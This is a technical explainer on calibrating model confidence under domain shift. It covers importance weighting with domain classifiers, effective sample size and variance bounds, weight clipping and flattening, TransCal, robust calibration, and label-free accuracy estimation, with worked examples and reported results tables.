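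Training the classifier with log loss helps make the weights accurate. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that the error in the weights is small when the classifier's log loss is close to the lowest achievable value. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for weights capped at a suitable maximum. According to the same paper, plain logistic regression has the right form when both input distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as two normal distributions. In Dong and colleagues' example, the two normal distributions have means of −0.5 and +0.5, and the true weight is exactly $e^x$, which logistic regression on $x$ can learn.

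Park and colleagues bound the error that an imperfect classifier introduces into the weights. If no weight exceeds $U$, the mean squared error of the weights is at most $2(1+U)^4$ times the classifier's excess squared error. This factor grows quickly with $U$ and is already 512 for $U = 3$, as in the easy/hard example. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error will usually be far smaller.

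A flexible classifier can also memorize the source questions in its training set. It then assigns them a $c$ near 0, which shrinks their weights even if they resemble target questions. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this by splitting the data into folds and computing each source example's weight with a classifier that never saw that example. Afrin and Shihab skipped this step because their domain classifier had only 24 source questions and 16 target questions to learn from for each pair of tasks.

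Some methods estimate the ratio without a classifier. Kimura and Hino describe several that fit the ratio directly, as well as kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the weighted source averages of many features equal the target averages. An example's similarity to the target data can't replace the ratio. A trivia question about vitamins may resemble many medical questions, but if such questions are as common in the trivia set as in the medical set, its weight should be 1. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* shows this formally with pairs of distributions that lie closer and closer together in space while the differences between their densities do not shrink.

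### Which features to give the classifier

In high dimensions, almost any two collections of inputs are easy to tell apart, often by details unrelated to correctness. Most methods therefore train the domain classifier on features extracted by a neural network. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2019 paper by You and colleagues, uses a small two-layer classifier on such features, and Pampari and Ermon adopted its approach. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the ratio first on the original inputs and then on learned features.

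The same approach works for text. In *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026), the language encoder RoBERTa-large turns each passage into features, and logistic regression on those features produces the weights. Afrin and Shihab used simpler features, the frequencies of single words and word pairs in the question, and counted rare ones more heavily.

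When the weights are computed from features, the identity instead assumes that, among inputs with the same features, confidence and correctness are distributed the same way in both domains. In the easy/hard example, suppose that the operators give the domain classifier only the length of each question, and that easy and hard questions are equally long. The best possible classifier then outputs $c = \rho$ for every question, so all the weights are 1 and the fitted temperature stays at 1. The target answers keep a confidence of 0.8 although only 60% are correct. The weights still look ideal, since they average 1 and none is large.

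Park and colleagues also train the features so that a classifier cannot easily tell the domains apart. This keeps the weights small and improves overlap in the feature space, but features that lose information about the domain may also lose the difference between easy and hard inputs.

### Pampari and Ermon's test with known weights

Pampari and Ermon first tested the method where they knew the true weights. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, and trained a small image network called LeNet-5 to tell the two classes apart. The source and target contained the same two classes in different proportions. For the first pair the ratio was 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target, so the first class went from 20% to 80% of the images and had a weight of 4, while the second had a weight of 1/4. The researchers trained the network on 70%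 of the source images, fitted the calibrators on the other 30%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. These are the ECE values on the target for temperature scaling:

| Class ratio, source to target | No calibrator | Unweighted | Weighted | Fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 to 4:1 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 2:5 to 3:4 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5:1 to 1:3 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
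| 2:3 to 5:1 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

On the first pair, ordinary temperature scaling barely improved on the raw confidences, while the weighted version came within 0.003 of a temperature fitted with target labels. The third pair shows the same pattern. On the second pair, the class proportions hardly changed, and there was little to correct. More surprisingly, a large shift did little harm on the fourth pair. Its first class went from 40% to 83% of the images, but the network's ECE was only 0.020 without a calibrator. Results were similar for Platt scaling, where ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.040 on the first pair. It rose slightly on the second, from 0.018 to 0.023, though fitting with target labels gave 0.024 there.

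Pampari and Ermon call a change in class proportions covariate shift, but it can be label shift as well. If every image clearly shows one class, the probability of that class given the image is 1 in both domains, whatever the proportions. The change then affects only how common each image is, as covariate shift requires. Since the images within each class are distributed as before, the ratio $P_t(x)/P_s(x)$ for an image equals its class's share of the target domain divided by that class's share of the source domain, which gives the weights of 4 and 1/4.

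This equivalence fails for ambiguous images. A blurred photograph, for example, may be equally likely to arise from either class. The probability that it belongs to the first class is then 0.2 when the class ratio is 1 to 4, and 0.8 when the ratio is 4 to 1. Because the probability of the class given the image has changed, the covariate-shift assumption is false for this image. Weights based on the true class remain correct, because they require only label shift. A perfect domain classifier, however, would give the photograph a weight of 1, since such photographs are equally common in both domains, and the identity would no longer hold for it. The CIFAR-10 test therefore shows how well weighting can perform with correct weights. Operators without target labels do not know the target class proportions, so they would have to estimate the weights from the images.

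### What happens with noisy weights or few examples

Pampari and Ermon ran three more tests of temperature scaling in the CIFAR-10 setting. In the first, they kept the source ratio at 8 to 1 and moved the target ratio progressively further from it. As the gap grew, the weighted calibrator's ECE stayed close to that of a calibrator fitted with target labels, while the unweighted calibrator's ECE rose further above both.

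In the second, they added random noise to the correct weights. Calibration worsened as the noise grew, and with enough noise it became worse than with no calibrator at all. Faulty weights can thus undo the benefit of both weighting and temperature scaling.

Finally, the researchers reduced the number of graded source examples. Every method performed worse, but weighting lost its advantage, and with very few examples it could do worse than the unweighted fit. Weighting loses more because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the fit, which makes the result more variable. The researchers expect the number of examples needed to depend on the data, such as the number of classes.

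### Pampari and Ermon's results with estimated weights

Pampari and Ermon then tested 20 shifts from one set of real images to another, where they had to estimate the weights. Office-31 shows 31 kinds of object in Amazon product images, sharp digital camera photographs and low-resolution webcam pictures. Digits pairs two sets of handwritten numerals, MNIST and USPS. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of object in art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs. For Office-31, they trained a network on the source domain alone. For the other two, they used CDAN, a training method that also uses unlabeled target images and pushes the network toward features that look alike in both domains.

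The domain classifier was a small neural network that took the trained image network's features as input. The researchers normalized the resulting importance weights but did not cap them. Averaging their temperature-scaling figures over the moves within each collection gives these ECE values on the target.

| Collection | Moves | No calibrator | Unweighted | Weighted | Fitted with target labels | Moves where weighting lowered ECE |
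|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 6 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 3 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0.119 | 0.091 | 2 |
| Office-Home | 12 | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 | 6 |

Weighting beat the unweighted temperature in 11 of the 20 moves and lost in 9. From webcam pictures to Amazon images, it cut ECE from 0.136 to 0.039, close to the 0.028 achieved with target labels. From MNIST to USPS, it cut ECE from 0.196 to 0.130. But from Amazon images to webcam pictures, it raised ECE from 0.045 to 0.081, more than twice the uncorrected network's 0.036. From product images to art in Office-Home, it raised ECE from 0.038 to 0.085. Across Office-Home, weighted temperature scaling was barely better than no calibrator, while a temperature fitted with target labels cut the error by about two thirds.

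Weighting helped Platt scaling far more consistently. It lowered the ECE in 18 of the 20 moves, left it unchanged in one, and raised it in one, from 0.082 to 0.125 when moving from Amazon images to camera photographs. One likely reason is that unweighted Platt scaling had more error to correct. For problems with many classes, Pampari and Ermon's Platt scaling is a multinomial logistic regression on all of the network's outputs, and its many parameters can fit peculiarities of the source. From product images to art, the unweighted version had an ECE of 0.306, three times that of the raw confidences, and weighting reduced it to 0.085. Averaged over the 20 moves, weighting cut the ECE of Platt scaling from 0.140 to 0.084 and that of temperature scaling from 0.096 to 0.088.

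The choice of baseline affects how large the gains appear. Pampari and Ermon highlight the move from clip art to product images, where ECE fell from 0.133 for the uncorrected network to 0.064. Unweighted temperature scaling had already reduced it to 0.079, so most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration on the source.

Pampari and Ermon suggest two explanations for the failures on Office-31: the domain classifier may have overfitted because the Amazon set is much larger than the other two, and there may have been too few images to fit the calibrators. The second explanation has some support, because from Amazon images to camera photographs, even a temperature fitted with target labels had an ECE of 0.047, worse than the 0.038 of the raw confidences. Pampari and Ermon did not test whether the probability of each class given the features was the same in both domains. Afrin and Shihab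 list four possible causes of failure with estimated weights: conditional shift, missing overlap, a wrong estimate of the ratio, and too little data. The CIFAR-10 experiments avoid the first three by design, but any of them may affect the real collections.

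## When do importance weights become unreliable, and what is done about it?

Even correct weights can give a poor calibrator. If hard questions are rare in the source domain but common in the target domain, a few graded answers get most of the weight, and the fitted temperature depends on whether the model happened to get those answers right. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) describe the same problem when importance weights are used to evaluate one decision policy with data gathered under another. The weighted estimate is right on average but can have very high variance.

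### Effective sample size

Suppose the operators average $n$ graded answers with weights $w_i$, and every answer has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ answers has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two match when $m$ equals the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

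It is $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight.

In the easy/hard example, a sample of 100 source questions has 75 easy ones with weight 1/3 and 25 hard ones with weight 3. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 233, so the effective sample size is $n_{\text{eff}} = 10{,}000/233 \approx 43$, less than half of the original 100.

Now suppose that only 1 of the 100 source questions is hard, while hard questions still make up 75% of the target. The hard question has a weight of 75, each easy one has a weight of about 0.25, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.8. If the model gets 90% of the easy questions right, the weighted accuracy is 0.98 when it gets the hard question right and 0.23 when it doesn't. The true target accuracy is 0.60.

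A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the weights are reliable either. A random sample of 100 questions from this source has a 37% chance of containing no hard questions. In that case, all the weights are equal and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 100, the maximum. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.25 instead of 1, and normalizing them removes that sign.

### The variance bound

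Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how much precision weighting costs when the weights are known exactly. They measure the difference between the domains by

$$d_2 = \sum_x \frac{P_t(x)^2}{P_s(x)} = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(X)^2\bigr],$$

which is the exponential of a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order 2. Since the weights average 1, their variance is $d_2 - 1$, and in a large sample $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n/d_2$. For any loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 whose target average is $R$,

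$$\text{Var}_s(w\ell) \le d_2 - R^2.$$

The bound holds because the variance of $w\ell$ is the average of $w^2\ell^2$ minus the square of the average of $w\ell$. Since $\ell$ is at most 1, $w^2\ell^2$ is at most $w^2$, which averages $d_2$. The more the weights vary, the more the estimated target loss can vary from one source sample to the next.

Cortes and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. For a calibrator chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

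$$R \le \hat{R}_w + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat{R}_w$ is the weighted average loss on $n$ graded examples and $M$ is the largest possible weight. With 10,000 graded answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the two added terms come to about 0.04 for the original easy/hard mix ($d_2 = 2.3$, $M = 3$). They come to 0.20 when hard questions are 1 in 100 of the source ($d_2 = 56$, $M = 75$). Choosing the best of many calibrators makes the margin wider. The paper also proves a lower bound that grows with $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/n}$, so a cleverer proof could not remove the dependence on $d_2$.

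Large weights are harmless if they are rare enough. In Dong and colleagues' example with two normal distributions, the weight $e^x$ has no upper limit, but $d_2$ is only $e \approx 2.7$, so 100 source examples have an effective sample size of about 37. Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee for such cases too, but the error shrinks more slowly as data accumulate.

Importance weights become seriously unreliable when the source is much narrower than the target. For two normal distributions, $d_2$ is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues simulated a classification task on both sides of that threshold. With a ratio of 0.75, the weighted learner's error fell quickly as the sample grew. With a ratio of 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. They also calculate that when the target is ten times as wide as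 the source, the largest weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so a few extreme examples dominate the fit however much data the operators collect.

### Normalizing, clipping and flattening

The simplest remedy is self-normalization, which rescales the weights to a fixed total, as the procedure for temperature scaling already does. It helps when the operators want to estimate a level, such as target accuracy, but it changes neither $n_{\text{eff}}$ nor the fitted temperature. According to Cortes and colleagues, when the target lies far from the source, almost all the weights in a sample are negligible, and after normalization the largest one outweighs all the others combined.

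Clipping replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing and $\lambda = 0$ makes all the weights equal. Both reduce variance by deliberately using incorrect weights. The table shows the results of using them, with normalized weights, to estimate target accuracy from the sample with 99 easy questions and 1 hard one. The true target accuracy is 0.60. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines the bias with the standard deviation.

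| Weights | Share of weight on the hard question | $n_{\text{eff}}$ | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Flattened, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 15% | 34 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Clipped at 10 | 29% | 12 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Full | 75% | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With so little data, the correct weights do worse than ignoring the shift, and the compromises do best. This ranking changes as the sample grows. With 10,000 source questions in the same proportions, the standard deviation for the full weights drops to 0.04, while the clipped estimate still averages 0.79 because more data doesn't remove the bias from clipping.

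The best cap depends on how much accuracy differs between easy and hard questions and on how many hard questions the sample contains, so a cap that worked for one pair of domains may be wrong for another. Cortes and colleagues caution that capping does not always improve performance.

### Park and colleagues' bound and learned features

Park and colleagues try to prevent large weights in the first place, by changing the features from which the domain classifier computes them. Their method starts from a bound on calibration error in the target domain. Write $r = (g - Y)^2$ for the squared gap between adjusted confidence and outcome, and $\hat{w}$ for the estimated weight. Then

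$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_t[r] &= \mathbb{E}_s[\hat{w}\,r] + \mathbb{E}_s[(w-\hat{w})\,r] \\ &\le \mathbb{E}_s[\hat{w}\,r] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_s[r] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[(w-\hat{w})^2\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

The left-hand side is the target Brier score, which is never smaller than the mean squared gap between confidence and the reliability curve. The last term is half the mean squared error of the weights. Replacing that error with its limit from the previous section, $2(1+U)^4\varepsilon$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight and $\varepsilon$ is the domain classifier's excess squared error, gives

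$$\text{squared calibration error on the target} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[(\hat{w}+\tfrac12)\,r\bigr] + (1+U)^4\,\varepsilon.$$

This bound is a weak guarantee. Even for $U = 3$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004 pushes it above 1, the largest value the error can take. For $U = 75$, the bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 33 million. The bound is loose even when the weights are perfect. In the easy/hard example, an adjusted confidence of 0.6 has no calibration error on the target, but the bound is 0.34.

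The added ½ also affects the fit, because Park and colleagues choose the temperature by minimizing the first term of the bound. It acts as a mild form of flattening. In the easy/hard example, it changes the weights from 1/3 and 3 to 5/6 and 3.5. The effective sample size of 100 source questions rises from 43 to 63, and the best adjusted confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

To keep $U$ small, the researchers train a small network to transform the image features so that a predictor can still tell the image classes apart but a domain classifier can't tell the domains apart. They then freeze these features, retrain the domain classifier on them, calibrate it with its own temperature, and fit the weighted temperature. The original classifier still chooses the class, but the confidence comes from the new predictor.

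They tested this on shifts between MNIST, USPS and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and between the domains of Office-31. Each figure is the target ECE averaged over ten runs on the same data.

| Move | Share of wrong answers | No calibrator | Unweighted temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 0.47 | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
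| MNIST to USPS | 0.23 | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| Camera photographs to Amazon | 0.70 | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weighting alone gave inconsistent results, removing most of the error on the move from USPS to MNIST but more than doubling it from MNIST to SVHN. Adding the learned features gave the lowest ECE on the other four moves, though not always because the weights were better. From camera photographs to Amazon images, ECE was 0.214 with the learned features and no weighting, so the new predictor accounts for nearly all of the gain. From USPS to MNIST, weighting lowered the ECE with learned features from 0.171 to 0.106.

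The results also varied between runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. From MNIST to SVHN, the full method's ECE had a mean of 0.086 and a standard deviation of 0.056. Park and colleagues trace this variation to the domain classifier, which gave the same images very different weights in different runs. Most MNIST images had weights near zero in this shift, so errors in the few large weights could not average out. From MNIST to USPS, the weights fluctuated even more, but they were spread over many examples, and the standard deviation of the ECE was only 0.015.

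### TransCal

Training features to look alike in both domains can worsen calibration. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, compared several such methods on Office-Home and found that those with higher target accuracy also had higher ECE. Their method, TransCal, leaves the adapted network unchanged and searches for the temperature with the lowest weighted ECE, using two additional devices to control the weights.

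TransCal flattens the weights with a learned exponent $\lambda$. It searches for $\lambda$ and the temperature $T$ together, so nobody has to set a cap for each task. The paper justifies flattening with a bound like the one above, in which errors in the weights matter less when the largest weight is smaller. This argument covers errors in estimating the weights but not the bias that flattening adds.

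The joint search has a weakness too, because it selects the exponent that minimizes the estimated error, which may not be the one that makes the estimate accurate. In the easy/hard example, every answer has a raw confidence of 0.8, so for any exponent, some temperature matches that confidence to the weighted accuracy and brings the weighted ECE to zero. The search therefore scores $\lambda = 1$, which gives the correct 0.60, the same as $\lambda = 0$, which gives 0.80.

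The other device is a control variate, a standard way to reduce noise with a quantity whose true average is known. The weights should average 1. If they average 1.2 in a particular sample, that sample contains too many heavily weighted examples, and its weighted error is probably too high. TransCal therefore subtracts a correction from its estimate $\hat{L}$:

$$\hat{L}^{*} = \hat{L} - \frac{\text{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\text{Var}(w)}\,(\bar{w} - 1).$$

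Here $\bar{w}$ is the average weight in the sample and $w\ell$ is an example's weighted error. TransCal repeats the step with the share of correct source answers. It assumes the model is calibrated on the source and uses the model's confidence to get the expected value of that share. Such a correction cannot raise the variance if the coefficient is the best one and the assumed average is right. An average of 1 is only an approximation for flattened weights, which average 0.87 in the easy/hard example with $\lambda = 0.5$.

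Wang, Long and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, on images and on Amazon product reviews from four departments, where the classifier judges whether a review is positive. The image networks came from the adaptation methods CDAN and MDD. VisDA moves from simulated images to real ones. These are average ECE values on the target:

| Test | Moves | No calibrator | Unweighted temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Fitted with target labels |
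|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, CDAN | 9 | 0.268 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| Office-Home, MDD | 6 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.116 | 0.061 |
| ImageNet to sketches, MDD | 1 | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.047 |
| VisDA, MDD | 1 | 0.305 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 0.074 |
| Product reviews | 12 | 0.167 | 0.092 | not tested | 0.059 | 0.022 |

TransCal had the lowest error of the label-free methods in every row, though its error was still about twice that of a temperature fitted with target labels. On the reviews, it beat the unweighted temperature in ten of the twelve moves between domains, tied in one and lost in one. Park and colleagues' method did worse than the unweighted temperature in three of its four rows.

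On Office-Home with CDAN, removing the exponent from TransCal raised its ECE only slightly, to 0.145. Removing the control variates instead raised it to 0.186, which is worse than ordinary temperature scaling. Noise in the weighted estimate therefore seems to have been the larger problem.

In a later comparison by competitors, TransCal's advantage over temperature scaling nearly disappeared. Dong and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on two of three digit datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) and tested it on the third, using each as the test set in turn. TransCal's ECE was about one percentage point lower than temperature scaling's on MNIST and USPS, and about two points higher on SVHN (0.637 against 0.613).

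*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) points out that both methods also have practical drawbacks. They need the model's internal features, as well as new weights and a new temperature for every new target domain.

### Using the weight as a temperature

The distributionally robust method of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, uses the ratio between the domains differently. It lowers the model's confidence on inputs that the source domain covers poorly:

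$$p_k(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{P_s(x)}{P_t(x)}\,z_k(x)\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{z_k(x)}{w(x)}\right).$$

Each input has its own temperature, equal to its importance weight. An input that is much more common in the target than in the source has a large weight, which makes its predicted probabilities more equal.

The formula is the solution to a game in which a predictor chooses class probabilities to minimize log loss on the target inputs, and an adversary chooses the true class probabilities to maximize it. The adversary must match certain averages of the labeled source data, so it has little freedom where source examples are plentiful. Where they are scarce, almost any labels are possible, and the predictor's safest choice is to give the classes nearly equal probabilities.

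If the rule were applied to fixed scores, it would lower a confidence of 0.8 to 0.61 on hard questions, which have weight 3, and raise it to 0.98 on easy ones, which have weight 1/3. The true accuracies are 0.5 and 0.9, so both changes move confidence closer to accuracy. But the rule depends on how unfamiliar a question is, and unfamiliar questions are not necessarily difficult. If the target had more easy questions than the source instead of fewer, the easy ones would have weight 3 and a confidence of 0.61, although the model gets 90% of them right. Wang, Liu and colleagues find that their method tends toward underconfidence.

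The method trains the classifier and the domain classifier together, so operators can't add it to a finished model as a calibrator. The classification loss also adjusts the estimated density ratio, and the researchers warn that the estimate may no longer match the true ratio. In their experiments, the estimate mostly stayed between 0.1 and 10, which limits the damage from any one value.

Their most striking result is on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for classifiers trained on ImageNet. On the images that the fewest annotators had matched to their label, the ECE was 0.013, compared with 0.262 for temperature scaling. The digit tests by Dong and colleagues show a smaller benefit. With LeNet-5, the ECE was 0.223 for the robust method and 0.277 for temperature scaling on MNIST, 0.155 and 0.227 on USPS, and 0.237 and 0.613 on SVHN. A calibrator given target labels stayed below 0.02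 on all three.

### Overlap against invariance

All of these methods depend on how the operators describe an input. The full prompt is the safest description. A fixed model is equally likely to answer a given prompt correctly in either domain, provided the right answer is the same, so covariate shift holds exactly. But almost no trivia prompts also appear among the medical ones. Given enough detail, a domain classifier can sometimes separate two sets of texts perfectly. Every source question then gets a weight close to zero, and after normalization the fit depends on differences between tiny numbers.

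Each feature added to the description can greatly reduce the amount of usable data. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each differs by one standard deviation between the domains. Then each feature multiplies $d_2$ by $e$, so $k$ features give $d_2 = e^k$. With 10,000 graded source questions, $n/d_2$ is about 3,700 for one feature, 500 for three, 67 for five, and less than one for ten.

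Compressing the prompts to a few features restores the overlap but can introduce conditional shift. Suppose the operators keep only the length of the question, and the model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. If 90% of short trivia questions are easy, the model gets $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ of them right. If only half of short medical questions are easy, it gets 70% right. Weights based on length would give an estimate of 86% for the short medical questions too.

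Features trained to hide the domain carry the same risk. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that target error can be high even when the features have the same distribution in both domains and source error is low.

For calibration, a short argument leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose that the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains and that confidence depends only on them. Average confidence is then some number $m$ in both. In each domain the ECE is at least the gap between $m$ and the accuracy there, so

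$$\text{ECE}_s + \text{ECE}_t \ge |A_s - A_t|,$$

where $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two accuracies. If the model is right 80% of the time on trivia and 60% on medicine, the two errors sum to at least 0.20, whatever the calibrator. Since the features look the same in both domains, every weight is 1. The fit uses source grades alone, and a calibrator that matches the source perfectly has an ECE of at least 0.20 on the target.

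*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) discusses two properties that are in tension. Support is whether the source covers the target, and invertibility is whether one can recover the original input from its features.

Operators can measure only one side of this trade-off. They can compute $n_{\text{eff}}$ from ungraded inputs, but they need target grades to find out whether accuracy given the features is the same in both domains. A high $n_{\text{eff}}$ is therefore not enough reason to choose a set of features. With no features, every weight is 1 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$, but the weighting corrects nothing.

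The operators can use the source grades to help choose features. They can keep the model's confidence and any features that help predict correctness among answers with the same confidence. They can drop features that only distinguish the domains, such as question formatting, because these reduce the effective sample size without correcting anything. But the source grades cannot reveal a feature that matters only in the target, such as whether a question asks for a drug dose.

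## Can the temperature be set from the target domain's own confidences?

Importance weighting uses the target inputs to set the weights, but it still fits the calibrator to source answers. If the source examples that look most like the target are no harder for the model than the rest, giving them more weight changes very little. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, show such a case in Office-Home. For the move from art to clip art, they sorted the source images into five groups by a domain classifier's estimate of how likely each image was to come from the target. The network's accuracy was about the same in all five groups, so no reweighting of the groups could reproduce its lower accuracy on the target.

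The operators also have the model's confidences on the target inputs. They can fit a temperature to those directly if they find a substitute for the missing grades.

### Matching average confidence to an estimated accuracy

A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Suppose the operators have an estimate $\hat{A}$ of the model's accuracy on the target. They can then choose the $T$ that satisfies

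$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_T(s_j) = \hat{A},$$

where the $s_j$ are the raw confidences on $n$ target inputs. For example, let half of the target answers have confidence 0.9 and the other half 0.7, with an estimated accuracy of 0.65. The raw average is 0.80, so $T$ has to be above 1. At $T = 2.4$, the two confidences become

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2.197}{2.4}\right) \approx 0.71, \qquad \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.847}{2.4}\right) \approx 0.59,$$

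which average 0.65.

The result depends heavily on the estimate. If the true accuracy is 0.65, different estimates give these temperatures:

| Estimated accuracy | $T$ | 0.9 becomes | 0.7 becomes | Average confidence minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.7 | 0.64 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| 0.65 | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 0.62 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.84 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
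| 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.15 |

An accuracy estimate that is too high makes $T$ too small and leaves the model overconfident. Any error in the estimate becomes an equal gap between average confidence and true accuracy, and ECE is at least as large as that gap. So if the estimate is off by ten percentage points, the ECE is at least 0.10.

Temperature scaling can't match every estimated accuracy. In the two-outcome form, dividing $\text{logit}(s)$ by a positive number can't change its sign, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5. If every confidence is above 0.5 and the estimated accuracy is 0.45, no temperature satisfies the equation. Platt scaling can satisfy it. For example, a slope of 1 and an offset of about −1.75 turn 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.61 and 0.29, which average 0.45. But Platt scaling has two parameters and the equation fixes only one, so the operators must choose the other.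 When the model picks among $K$ options and the calibrator divides all the option scores by $T$, the lower limit on the top probability is $1/K$ instead of 0.5.

Stated confidences below 0.5 cause a different problem, because a higher $T$ raises them. If half the answers have confidence 0.9 and half 0.2, temperatures of 0.7 and 2.1 both give an average of 0.54, and no temperature gives 0.60. This can't happen with the top probability among several options. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* that, in that case, the gap between average confidence and accuracy has a single minimum, which a simple search can find.

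Matching the average is also a weaker condition than calibration. In the example, the model may be right on 85% of the answers at 0.9 and 45% of those at 0.7, which still averages 65%. The adjusted confidences of 0.71 and 0.59 then have an ECE of 0.14, only slightly better than 0.15 for the raw confidences.

In practice, the weaker condition can be enough. Luo and colleagues designed accuracy matching for hospitals that cannot share patient records but can each report an accuracy and an average confidence, with random noise added for privacy. On the 15 most severe distortions of ImageNet photographs, its median ECE was 0.029, almost five times lower than without recalibration. The accuracies came from graded target examples, so this result shows how well matching can work when operators know the accuracy fairly well. Operators without graded examples have to estimate the accuracy.

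### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of the model's accuracy on the target is its average confidence there, but using that estimate to set the temperature is circular. If the operators fit a temperature on the source, average the adjusted target confidences, and then choose the temperature that produces that average, they get the source temperature back.

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC (Garg et al., 2022), avoids this by counting confidences instead of averaging them. As Penso and Goldberger describe the procedure, the operators choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of source answers with confidence above $t$ equals the source accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is then the share of target answers with confidence above the same $t$. For example, if the model gets 80% of the trivia questions right and 80% of its trivia answers have confidence above 0.62,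 then $t = 0.62$. If 65% of its medical answers have confidence above 0.62, its estimated accuracy on medicine is 65%.

The estimate is exact when

$$P_t(S > t,\ Y = 0) = P_t(S \le t,\ Y = 1),$$

that is, when wrong answers above the threshold are as common as right answers below it. The choice of $t$ guarantees this on the source, and ATC relies on it holding on the target too. It fails if the target merely has more hard questions at the same confidence levels, since identical confidence histograms always give the source accuracy.

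Another approach uses artificial shifts to estimate accuracy on the target. Deng and Zheng (2021) distort the source images by cropping, flipping, blurring and so on, which leaves their labels valid. Penso and Goldberger use 50 such distorted sets. For each set, they measure the network's accuracy and the set's distance from the original images, computed from the means and variances of the features. They then fit a straight line to these 50 points and use it to estimate accuracy on the real target from its distance. This assumes that real and artificial shifts at the same distance reduce accuracy by the same amount, which may not hold, since distortions like blurring don't produce changes like the one from photographs to clip art.

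The operators can also use the importance-weighted source accuracy, which requires covariate shift and overlap. PAPE, the estimator in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, is also meant for covariate shift.

All of these estimates use only the model under test, its features and the two datasets. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a second model, CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions and whose training data cover many more kinds of images. Their method has four steps:

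1. Compute CLIP's class probabilities for the target images. These are almost uniform at first, so choose a temperature for CLIP that brings them as close as possible to the tested model's probabilities.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, with more weight on whichever model is more confident.
3. Score each image by how well the tested model's probabilities agree with this average.
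4. Choose a threshold on the source scores as in ATC, and apply it to the target scores.

The second model helps if it is right on images where the tested model is wrong. If both make the same mistakes, their agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The threshold set on the source domain must also work on the target domain.

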